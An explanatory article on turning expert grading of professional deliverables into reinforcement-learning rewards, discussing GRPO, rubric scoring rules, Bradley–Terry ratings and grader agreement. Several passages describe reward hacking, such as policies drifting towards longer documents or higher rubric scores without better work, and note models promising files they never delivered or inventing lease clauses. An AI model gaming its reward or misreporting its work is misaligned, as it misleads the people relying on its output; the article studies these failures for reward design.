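# Expert-graded evaluations of professional work as models for training rewards

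## What are expert-graded work evaluations, and why look to them for training rewards?

Expert-graded work evaluations test AI systems on tasks from ordinary professional jobs. A system receives the kind of request that a lawyer, nurse or accountant might get from a client or manager, along with the relevant files, and produces a finished piece of work, the deliverable. Expert graders, who do that job themselves, then judge it. One of the best known of these evaluations, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, collected from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It was built to measure AI systems, but developers also use scores to train them, and for much professional work nobody has a dependable way of producing those scores automatically. Expert-graded evaluations show what happens when skilled people produce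 the scores by hand, which makes them useful to anyone designing a reward, the number that a training algorithm tries to raise.

OpenAI's conference poster for *GDPval* prints one task in full. The model acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club offers new and prospective members a secondary membership, the "hale club", which lets them live on the property while they buy or build a home there, and the concierges manage the reservations. The model is given two Word files, one with the steps for entering these reservations and one with screenshots, and has to write a standard operating procedure as a PDF. The document must be easy to follow, carry professional branding and work in print and on a screen, because the whole concierge team will use it as the official reference.

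A program could confirm that the PDF opens, and perhaps that it includes every step from the first file. It could not compare the PDF with a single correct version, because none exists. Two good writers would divide the steps and lay out the pages differently, and both documents might work. The PDF should let a new concierge enter a reservation without making a mistake, and someone who has done the job is well placed to judge whether it does. Patwardhan and colleagues found that expert graders often weigh structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness. They therefore had experts compare deliverables side by side, including a human professional's own answer, called the reference deliverable.

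Some professional tasks have a right answer, but the answer may be only part of the work. In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), an evaluation of tax work, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027 and lose the tax break if the sale were delayed past then. The agent would have received full marks under an answer key that listed only "either date", but not from a tax adviser, who would have noticed the missing deadline.

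### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, makes several attempts at the same task. The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Each attempt gets a score, called a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that attempts like the better ones become more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely. This doesn't require examples of good answers, but it does require a way to tell good attempts from bad.

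"Better" needs a baseline, and algorithms differ in where they get it. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which drops the second network and uses the other attempts at the same question as the baseline. If an attempt *i* has reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

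Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two further terms keep training steady. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of an attempt, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the policy writes the concierge's procedure four times and a grader scores the attempts 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If a harsher grader takes 0.2 off every score, the mean also falls by 0.2, the standard deviation stays the same, and the advantages do not change. Halving every score does not change them either. GRPO uses only the order and relative spacing of the scores within a group, so a severe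 grader does no harm as long as the same severity applies to all four attempts. If different people grade different attempts, differences in their severity change the advantages.

If all four attempts score 0.7, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the attempts were wrong. Near-ties cause a different problem. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 produce advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as large as those from a group with real differences in quality, because the formula divides by a very small standard deviation. The policy therefore trains on grading noise if that is what caused the 0.01 differences.

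### Checkable and judged rewards

Reinforcement learning of this kind has had its clearest successes where a program can compute the reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using rewards computed by fixed rules. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming contests, a compiler ran the code against a set of test cases. A second reward of equal weight covered the format of the response. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning, yet accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

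For general requests, which have no answer to check, the same team used judged rewards in training the later DeepSeek-R1. They trained a reward model, a network that outputs a score, on 66,000 pairs of responses, with another DeepSeek model supplying the preferences. They considered such rewards much less dependable, and gave writing as an example of a task for which a reliable reward is hard to construct. They think machines could surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, but that progress on other tasks may be slow because robust feedback is lacking. The concierge's procedure and the tax advice are among those other tasks, at least until someone finds a way to grade them that a training run can use.

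The division is less sharp than it looks. A deliverable that no program can score as a whole may still have parts that are easy to check, and a rubric, a list of criteria for one task, is a way of using them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a reward. A model grader, an AI model that grades in place of a person, marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

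r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

One scheme from Gunjal and colleagues gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. For the golf club's PDF, the essential criterion might be that every reservation step appears in order, the important one that each screenshot sits beside the step it illustrates, and the optional one that the club's branding appears on every page. A PDF that met only the first two would earn 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifiable reward is the special case in which the only criterion is that the answer matches the key.

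The formula still depends on judgement. Someone has to choose the criteria and their weights, and a grader has to decide whether a given screenshot illustrates a given step. A rubric is therefore only as good as the knowledge of the work that goes into it, and professionals can supply that knowledge.

### What a reward needs and an evaluation does not

A grading method that is excellent for measuring models can be unusable for training them, most obviously because training needs far more scores. For its published GDPval results on 220 tasks, OpenAI sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions at every training step, for 10,400 steps, and so needed about 5.3 million scores. The scores also have to come quickly, because the policy changes as it trains and scores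 for old attempts become less useful. Guo and colleagues made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluation took too long, even though programs do much of the checking in that field. An expert comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average.

A reward must also distinguish between attempts by the same model at the same task. An evaluation doesn't have to, because it can compare a model with another model or a professional by averaging wins and losses over many tasks. Those wins and losses may be nearly useless as rewards within a GRPO group. The expert graders preferred the deliverables of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to the human ones only 12.5% of the time. If a win scored 1 and anything else 0, and each attempt had an independent 12.5% chance of winning, all four attempts in a group would score 0 about 59% of the time (0.875 to the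 fourth power), and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. The real share would probably be higher, since the chance of winning varies by task and is close to zero on some. The same problem occurs when a strong model wins nearly every time. A finer score would help, and so would comparing the attempts with one another instead of with the professional's work.

More accurate grading does not always make a policy learn faster. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model's scores for a policy's attempts vary little, the policy improves slowly on both the reward model's scores and the true reward. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still score them almost alike, so a policy may learn more slowly from the more accurate of two reward models. The result also depends on the policy, because a reward model that gives one policy's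 attempts widely varying scores may give another's similar scores. A high rate of agreement with experts, the figure people usually quote for a model grader, is therefore not enough to show how well a policy would learn from that grader.

Optimising a model against a grader can also lead to reward hacking, where the reward goes up without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. Suppose a grader slightly favours long documents. In an evaluation, this bias adds some error to the scores of models that happen to write at length, and a careful reader can allow for it. In training, longer documents earn a higher reward, so each update pushes the policy towards writing them. Guo and colleagues did not use reward models on their reasoning tasks for this reason. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, they used the preference reward for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because they had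 found that more steps could lead to hacking. Rubric-based rewards can be hacked too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose rubric scores rose while graders without the rubric preferred the model it had started from.

### Two lines of work that met in 2025

OpenAI announced GDPval in September 2025 in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, which presented it as the latest in a series of evaluations that began with exam questions and went on to software repairs and paid freelance programming. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, followed in October, and APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, in early 2026. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the three for the research group Epoch AI. The Remote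 Labor Index consists of 240 real projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, mostly multimedia work, which took 29 hours on average. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours, and APEX-Agents tasks, from banking, consulting and corporate law, take about two. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, experts judge the AI's work against a human's, whereas in APEX-Agents a model checks the work against a rubric. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now also cover medicine, software engineering and accounting. Evaluation designers disagree about which work to test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, and concentrate instead on fields such as chip design and quantitative trading.

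Rubrics came from education, where teachers had long used them to mark work consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI researchers adopted them. Until about 2023, rubrics served mainly to evaluate language models. The success of verifiable rewards in mathematics and coding then showed that open-ended tasks lacked anything similar, and researchers began to use written criteria to guide training as well. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, appeared in July 2025, two months before GDPval. For part of the study, they trained a model using some of the prompts and criteria from HealthBench, an evaluation of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

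GDPval began as an evaluation and came close to providing a training reward. The professionals who wrote its tasks also wrote scoring rubrics for their occupations, and OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 additional training to see whether it could do better on the evaluation. The model improved, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the reward or give the size of the gain.

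## How do professionals grade a deliverable?

A professional can judge a deliverable by comparing it with a colleague's (as in GDPval), deciding whether a client would accept it (the Remote Labor Index), or checking it against criteria that an expert wrote in advance (HealthBench and several newer evaluations). These methods produce different kinds of score, and a policy would learn different things from training on each.

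### Comparison with a colleague's work

GDPval depends on its experts' judgement, so OpenAI chose them carefully. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks, with at least five professionals in each occupation.

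The experts based their tasks on work from their own careers and supplied a finished deliverable with each one. OpenAI's models screened the submissions for problems such as missing files or tasks that looked like they would take only five minutes, but the experts could overrule the models. People then reviewed every task at least three times, and five times on average. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Someone in the occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third reviewer worked with the expert who wrote the task until it was good enough.

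The check that a colleague could complete the task matters for a reward because, if a request leaves out something essential, a model will fill the gap correctly in some attempts and not in others, and the reward will partly measure luck. The expert graders later rated about 89% of the tasks as well specified and about 8% as underspecified. The 220 tasks behind OpenAI's published results, five from each occupation, are public.

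An expert from the occupation opens the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranks the deliverables by how well they fulfil the request, and writes a detailed justification. Three experts grade each of a model's three deliverables, so the model receives nine verdicts per task.

The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI removed the models' names from the file names but left the style and content alone. Its own models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognises these traits can tell which deliverable came from a machine, and may mark it up or down as a result. In training, such a bias would matter most when some of a policy's attempts had these traits and others didn't. If graders marked down work that looked machine-made, training would reward the policy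 for hiding these traits, even if the work was otherwise no better.

The simplest reward from this procedure is 1 for beating the professional, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. OpenAI uses the same values when it measures how often graders agree. Averaging three graders gives seven possible rewards instead of three. Whoever designs the reward has to choose how much a tie is worth. The public GDPval leaderboard, as Epoch AI describes it, reports both the share of wins and the share of wins and ties together. Rewarding only wins gives a policy nothing for matching the professional, while counting ties as wins gives it nothing extra for beating them.

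In the original 2025 results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In OpenAI's later results, the top model reached roughly 74%. A comparison with the same professional becomes less informative as a model gets closer to winning every time. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human deliverables with work from increasingly strong models, and a training run could do the same.

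Deliverables that lose to a professional's can vary widely in quality. OpenAI asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's deliverables were on tasks where it had lost to the professional. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the professional's was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work that would do harm in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. All of these deliverables would earn a reward of 0, so the reward would not train a policy to produce a slightly weak report rather than a dangerous one.

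The number also leaves out the graders' reasons, which can show what a model needs to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the written justifications by theme and found that models lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok, for example, often promised files that they didn't provide. Many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors. The team wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. Without further training, the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

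### Turning comparisons into scores

If two attempts both lose to the professional, their rewards don't show which was better. Experts could instead rank a policy's attempts against one another. GDPval's procedure allows this, since graders can rank more than two deliverables at once.

The usual way to turn such results into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives each deliverable *i* a strength *sᵢ* and assumes that

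P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Two deliverables of equal strength each win half the time, and a larger gap in strength makes the stronger one more likely to win. To fit the model, a program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between strengths matter.

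Suppose experts compare two versions of the golf club's reservation procedure four times, and version A beats version B three times. A's odds of winning are 3 to 1, so the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If B also beats version C three times out of four, the model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, though nobody has compared the two. Experts therefore don't have to judge every pair, which helps when a comparison takes over an hour.

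The prediction depends on quality being a single scale. No set of strengths can reproduce the results if experts prefer A to B and B to C for more accurate steps, but prefer C to A for much clearer screenshots.

A single ranking causes a different problem. If one expert ranks four attempts once, the best attempt wins all three of its comparisons, and the model has no finite solution because raising that attempt's estimated strength always improves the fit slightly. A designer could instead use the share of comparisons each attempt won, which would be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. But these shares would be the same whether the best attempt was far ahead or the expert could barely tell the attempts apart.

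Repeated comparisons show how far apart two deliverables are in quality. When two attempts are close, experts sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other, and the model estimates a small gap. When one is much better, it wins nearly every time. Some of the inconsistency between graders is therefore useful for estimating the gap.

Strengths fitted only to comparisons among a policy's own attempts cannot show whether any attempt is good enough to use, no matter how many comparisons the experts make. The best of four procedures receives a positive advantage whether all four are good or all four are bad. This is often acceptable in training, which only needs a direction for improvement, but it doesn't show when the policy has reached a professional standard.

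### Would a client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures deliverables directly against that standard. They recruited 358 freelancers through the marketplace Upwork, who had completed 89 earlier jobs on average. They bought samples of the freelancers' past work for an average of $41 each, removed projects unsuitable for a standard test, such as those requiring conversations with a client, and added some from other sources. Each of the final 240 projects consists of a brief, any input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, game development and audio production.

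Trained evaluators and subject experts do the grading, so unlike in GDPval a grader may not work in the field in question. The instructions tell evaluators to set aside their own taste and take the view of a reasonable client who has commissioned the project. They read the brief, study the professional's deliverable, inspect the AI system's files and choose one of three ratings:

1. The AI deliverable doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
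2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's.

Three evaluators independently rate each deliverable and give written reasons for their ratings, and the majority decides. A rating of 2 or 3 counts as a success. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

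Evaluators also use the professional's work to decide which mistakes to tolerate. If the freelancer's deliverable has a small flaw or lacks something inessential, they must forgive the same shortcoming in the AI system's version. But they should stop and fail the project as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. This saves time, but their written reasons may not list everything that was wrong, which makes them an incomplete account of the worst deliverables for anyone hoping to train on them.

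Mazeika and colleagues then rechecked every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, which was feasible because there were so few. Two of them also regraded one randomly chosen model's deliverable from each of 50 projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. A training run would need a similar check on acceptances, since a policy will produce more of whatever graders wrongly accept. The check would take more effort as the policy improved and graders accepted more of its work.

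The team first tried a separate rubric for each project, but in preliminary evaluations a deliverable could technically satisfy its rubric and still fall below professional standards, particularly in fields such as design, where quality is hard to specify. A logo might have the right name, colours and file format and still look amateurish. The team therefore chose an overall judgement, much as reviewers assess a paper or a grant application. Rubrics may still be useful for design, since better criteria might have caught more of the failures, but the team found it difficult to write down what made the work acceptable even with access to the original professionals.

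If the majority verdict were used as a reward, it would be 1 for work a client would accept and 0 for everything else. The agents of 2025 would almost always have received 0, since the best of them, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.8%. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, about 90% of GRPO groups of four attempts would contain only failures and provide no signal for training the policy.

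Scores have risen quickly since then. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. That November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newer model. If each attempt at a project independently had a 41.3% chance of success, four attempts would all fail about 12% of the time and all succeed about 3% of the time. The other 85% of groups would contain both successes and failures, which would give the model something to learn from. The real share would be lower, because a model that succeeds once on a project is more likely to succeed on it again. Still, a reward that was nearly useless for the models of 2025 could now work on many projects.

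A reward based only on whether a client would accept the work would not measure progress on work that clients still reject. One project asks for a 3D model and photorealistic images of a new version of a client's engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one. According to the Center for AI Safety, Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs had a rounded, low-effort design, and a client would not have accepted the result. It would therefore have earned 0, the same as the worse rings.

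Mazeika and colleagues measured this sort of progress by showing evaluators two AI deliverables for the same project, along with the professional's, and asking which AI deliverable was closer to being acceptable and which had the higher overall quality. The answer about quality decided the comparison if both AI deliverables were acceptable, and otherwise the answer about acceptability did.

The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results and rescaled the strengths so that the human professionals scored 1,000 and a 400-point gap meant odds of 10 to 1. Ratings on this scale are commonly called Elo scores, after the chess rating system. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, which gives Manus odds of about 1.8 to 1 of beating Gemini. The comparisons therefore separated two agents that both failed nearly every project, but they measured the distance to professional work less exactly. Manus's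 score implies that it would win about 5.6% of contests with the professional, more than twice its measured automation rate, because the model fits all of an agent's comparisons with a single score.

This rule seems more useful for training than the yes-or-no verdict it accompanies. It can rank four rings even if a client would reject them all, and it still places an acceptable ring above an unacceptable one with more attractive images. But it requires more expert judgements, since four attempts need up to six comparisons rather than four verdicts.

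### Criteria written in advance

In a rubric-based evaluation, experts do most of their work before any AI system attempts the task. They list what a good answer must contain, and a model usually checks each answer against that list. When a model does the grading, more attempts don't require more expert time, which suits a training method that grades many attempts at the same task.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how experts write such lists. It contains 1,100 questions in law and finance from 182 professionals. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients might really ask, and 10 to 30 criteria for each.

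Every criterion has a whole-number weight between −10 and +10, excluding zero. Positive weights are for things an answer should contain, and negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Experts first chose one of six levels of importance and then a weight within that level, which was meant to make the weights more consistent. Something essential gets 8 to 10, something that makes an answer noticeably better gets 4 to 7, and an optional extra gets 1 to 3. The negative levels mirror these, with −8 to −10 reserved for errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical.

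The experts also had to follow rules about wording. A criterion should test one thing, have a true-or-false answer on which most readers would agree, and not repeat another criterion. It should also contain all the information needed to apply it, because the grader may not have the source material. In the version of Surge AI's GDP.pdf run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the model grader is given the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the long PDF that the question is about. A criterion for that grader would need to say "gives the total as $4.2 million" instead of "gives the correct total".

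A second expert reviewed and edited each PRBench rubric, and an automated check screened it for breaches of the rules. Independent experts then accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

The finished rubrics show that, even with these rules, careful experts can make a criterion easy to apply by adding a threshold that their profession doesn't use. One question asks how to keep a bank's liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without being forced to sell assets. An answer earns 10 points for giving the correct formula for the ratio and another 10 for listing at least three numerical warning signs. A grader can easily count the signs, but an answer with two excellent ones would earn nothing for them. Another 10-point criterion requires all four of a list of steps. An answer with three of them gets no credit, although under the rules each criterion should test a single thing.

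The number of criteria per task varies widely between evaluations. According to totals that Akyürek and colleagues collected, HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, about 10 per conversation, and PRBench has about 18 per question. The original APEX, the forerunner of APEX-Agents, has 5,818 criteria for 200 tasks, about 29 each. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, about 13 each.

PRBench uses HealthBench's scoring formula, which resembles the one in *Rubrics as Rewards* but allows for negative weights:

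score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

"Meeting" a negative criterion means committing the fault it describes. In the 2025 results, the highest average scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, and 0.39 and 0.37 on the harder half of the questions. An average of 0.5 could mean that half of the answers were satisfactory, or that every answer contained half of what the experts wanted and none was fit to send to a client.

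### Three ways to add up a rubric

A deliverable's grade can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In an invented example, a shopkeeper wants to leave a lease early and asks a lawyer to explain the options. An AI system drafts the memo, and an expert's rubric has ten criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | First draft |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the tenant may end the lease after the third year | +10 | Met |
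| Gives 30 June as the last day for giving notice | +10 | Met |
| Says that notice must go to the landlord's agent in writing | +8 | Met |
| Says that leaving early costs three months' rent | +8 | Met |
| Gives that cost as $13,500 | +7 | Met |
| Warns that the tenant must repair any damage first | +6 | Met |
| Mentions subletting as an alternative | +4 | Not met |
| Recommends a next step | +4 | Met |
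| Fits on two pages | +3 | Met |
| Relies on residential tenancy law, which doesn't apply to shops | −6 | Met, so the fault is present |

The positive weights add up to 60. The draft earns 56 of these points and loses 6 for relying on the wrong law, so its weighted score is 50/60, or 0.83. The draft also quotes a clause that isn't in the lease, but none of the ten criteria covers this because the expert didn't think of it.

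Under all-pass scoring, the draft gets 0 because it omits subletting and relies on the wrong law. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, GDP.pdf uses this rule for its headline score, the share of attempts that meet every criterion. The average share of criteria met is a secondary figure.

Under gated scoring, one serious error reduces the score to 0 regardless of the rest. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, combines a gate with all-pass scoring. A deliverable must meet every criterion, and it scores 0 if a separate check finds a material hallucination, meaning a significant statement that contradicts the source documents or has no basis in them. The invented clause would fail that check. Gated scoring can also allow partial credit. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming evaluation from the company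 Cognition, gives 0 to code that fails any "blocking" check and a weighted score to all other code.

The next table compares these rules on the first draft and three corrected versions.

| Version of the memo | Weighted | All-pass | Gated, weighted | Gated, all-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented clause removed | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| All ten criteria satisfied, invented clause still there | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
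| Everything corrected | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

If these were four attempts in a GRPO group, a weighted reward without a gate would train the policy to mention subletting and avoid residential law. It would not discourage the invented clause, since the last two memos receive the same score. All-pass scoring without the gate has the same weakness here. With the gate, weighted credit would reward removing the clause and give a further reward for fixing the other faults. All-pass scoring with the gate would reward only the last memo, so the policy would get no signal that a nearly finished memo is better than a poor one.

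Weighted scoring also lets small merits make up for a large omission. A memo whose only fault was omitting the deadline for notice would score 50/60, the same as the first draft, even though the client might miss the date and have to stay in the lease. A gate based on hallucinations wouldn't help, because an omission isn't a false statement. The expert would have to make the deadline a blocking criterion.

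Under all-pass scoring, a deliverable fails if it misses any criterion, however trivial, so the standard becomes very strict as rubrics grow. Harvey LAB-AA has between 44 and 90 criteria per task, with a median of 55. A system with an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 55 criteria would meet them all only about a third of the time. At 90%, it would do so about three times in a thousand. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes "near-pass" rates, which allow one or two missed criteria. Without them, a memo that missed one criterion would look the same as a memo that missed all 55. A weak policy trained on the all-pass rule would have the same shortage of successes as one trained on the Remote Labor Index's verdicts.

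Evidence from experts supports including a gate. Until version 1.1, the headline figure for Harvey LAB-AA was the share of criteria met. In preference studies that Harvey ran, human experts named hallucinations as a primary factor in choosing between two otherwise comprehensive responses. The two companies then added the hallucination check and changed the headline figure. A memo that invented a clause would now get 0, but the gate only compares a deliverable with the documents supplied for the task. It doesn't check citations to case law or statutes, so a memo that invented a court case could still pass.

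A gate also makes the grader's mistakes more serious, since one false alarm reduces the whole score to zero. To guard against this, Harvey LAB-AA has one model list possible false statements and another recheck each one against the same documents and dismiss the false alarms.

A gate would probably make policies more cautious. A memo that is complete except for the point about subletting, worth 4 of the 60 points, would score 0.93. Adding that point would raise the score to 1.00, but a serious error in the new paragraph would drop it to 0. The addition is worth the risk only if the chance of such an error is below about 7%. A careful lawyer decides what to put in writing in a similar way. But if the gate were too sensitive, the policy could learn to leave out helpful material that was unlikely to be wrong.

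Akyürek and colleagues also calculate a normalised PRBench score, which runs from 0 for an answer with every fault and no merits to 1 for a perfect one. The first draft would get 0.85 on this scale rather than 0.83. Normalising makes scores more comparable between questions, but it doesn't change the GRPO advantages, because it shifts and stretches all the scores for one question in the same way. If the average over all questions is negative, PRBench raises it to zero, but individual answers can still score below zero. A training run should keep those negative scores, because otherwise a blank page and a harmful answer would earn the same reward.

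### Combining a rubric with comparison

Mazeika and colleagues found that rubrics missed some of what makes work professional, and GDPval's verdicts don't distinguish a harmless weakness from a dangerous one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* uses both methods. Industry experts built four multi-week business projects, which together contain 91 tasks and thousands of files. A task might call for a spreadsheet, a presentation or a memo, and some of its requirements are hidden in the files.

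Model graders first apply a pass-or-fail rubric that checks whether the deliverable follows the instructions, uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusions. They then compare it with another model's deliverable for the same task, once for the depth and rigour of the analysis and once for how professional it looks. To combine the results, Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into artificial head-to-head matches and fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model that also accounts for how reliable the judgements are. This gives each model a single Elo score.

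The two methods do not always rank models in the same order. In the results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 66.1% of the rubric checks and had an Elo score of 1,785. Another model in the same table passed 61.2% but had an Elo score of 1,800. The difference in Elo is small, and the margins of error for neighbouring models on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard often overlap. Still, Fable 5.2's five-point lead on the checks gave it no overall advantage, because the other model did better in the comparisons of analysis and presentation.

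A reward designer would have to decide how to trade these off. If the scores were added together, an attractive presentation could make up for a wrong conclusion. When the Remote Labor Index compares two AI deliverables, it considers quality only if both are acceptable. A rubric could apply a similar rule by ranking attempts on the essential checks first and using expert comparisons only to separate those that pass them all. The policy would then gain nothing from better-looking slides until the figures on them were right, and experts would spend their time on the differences that are hardest to write into a rubric.

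## How much do expert graders disagree?

Two experts who grade the same deliverable often reach different verdicts, and a reward built on those verdicts reflects the disagreement. Published agreement rates range from 57% to nearly 100%, but the evaluations calculate them differently, and some of the highest are less impressive than they look.

### The published figures

To measure agreement in GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For two experts with scores *H₁* and *H₂*,

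agreement = mean of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

A pair of experts scores 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if one has a preference and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they have opposite preferences. Agreement averaged 70.8%, which is roughly in line with the finding that other experts later judged 23% of GPT-5's losses to be wins.

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a client would accept an AI system's work. Mazeika and colleagues had revised the instructions and audited the evaluators until agreement reached at least 85%. When evaluators compared two AI deliverables and could call a tie, they gave the same answer only 56.9% of the time, but they chose opposite deliverables in just 5.9% of cases. If both figures describe pairs of evaluators, then in the other 37% of cases one evaluator chose a deliverable and the other called a tie. GDPval's formula gives half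 credit for those cases, so it would put agreement on the same verdicts at 75.5%.

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets an individual criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such verdicts from 186 physicians. Graders disagreed on 22.5% of the answer-criterion pairs. Most pairs (94%) had exactly two graders.

The highest and newest agreement figure comes from *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Google DeepMind evaluation of 200 professional tasks that depend on visual material such as blueprints, maps and X-rays. Three experts independently graded one deliverable for each of 50 tasks, criterion by criterion. They agreed 99.8% of the time by GDPval's formula.

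### How much agreement is luck?

Graders who ignored the work and gave verdicts at random would still agree some of the time. Suppose two GDPval experts each prefer the model's deliverable 40% of the time, prefer the professional's 50% of the time and call a tie 10% of the time, regardless of what the deliverables are like. They would have opposite preferences in 40% of cases (2 × 0.4 × 0.5), and only one would call a tie in 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the latter cases count as half an agreement, the agreement rate would be 1 − 0.40 − 0.18/2, or 51%. The real experts' rate was higher, at 70.8%, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

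Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for random graders and 1 for graders who always agree. With the invented split above, GDPval's kappa would be about 0.40. The true value is probably a little lower, because the results include weak models that lost most of their comparisons, and lopsided results raise chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa because they considered it less suited to ordered scores like theirs. However, kappa has a weighted version for ordered scores, and with half credit for a one-step difference, it is the same calculation as the one here.

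Correcting for chance agreement matters most for the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.9% of deliverables would agree 94.4% of the time, almost always because both had rejected the work, and kappa would be 0. If they each accepted 5% and still agreed 94.4% of the time, kappa would be about 0.41. The agreement rate alone doesn't show that evaluators picked out the same successes. The team rechecked 50 projects and found no wrongly rejected work, but with a sample that small, the rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's success rate.

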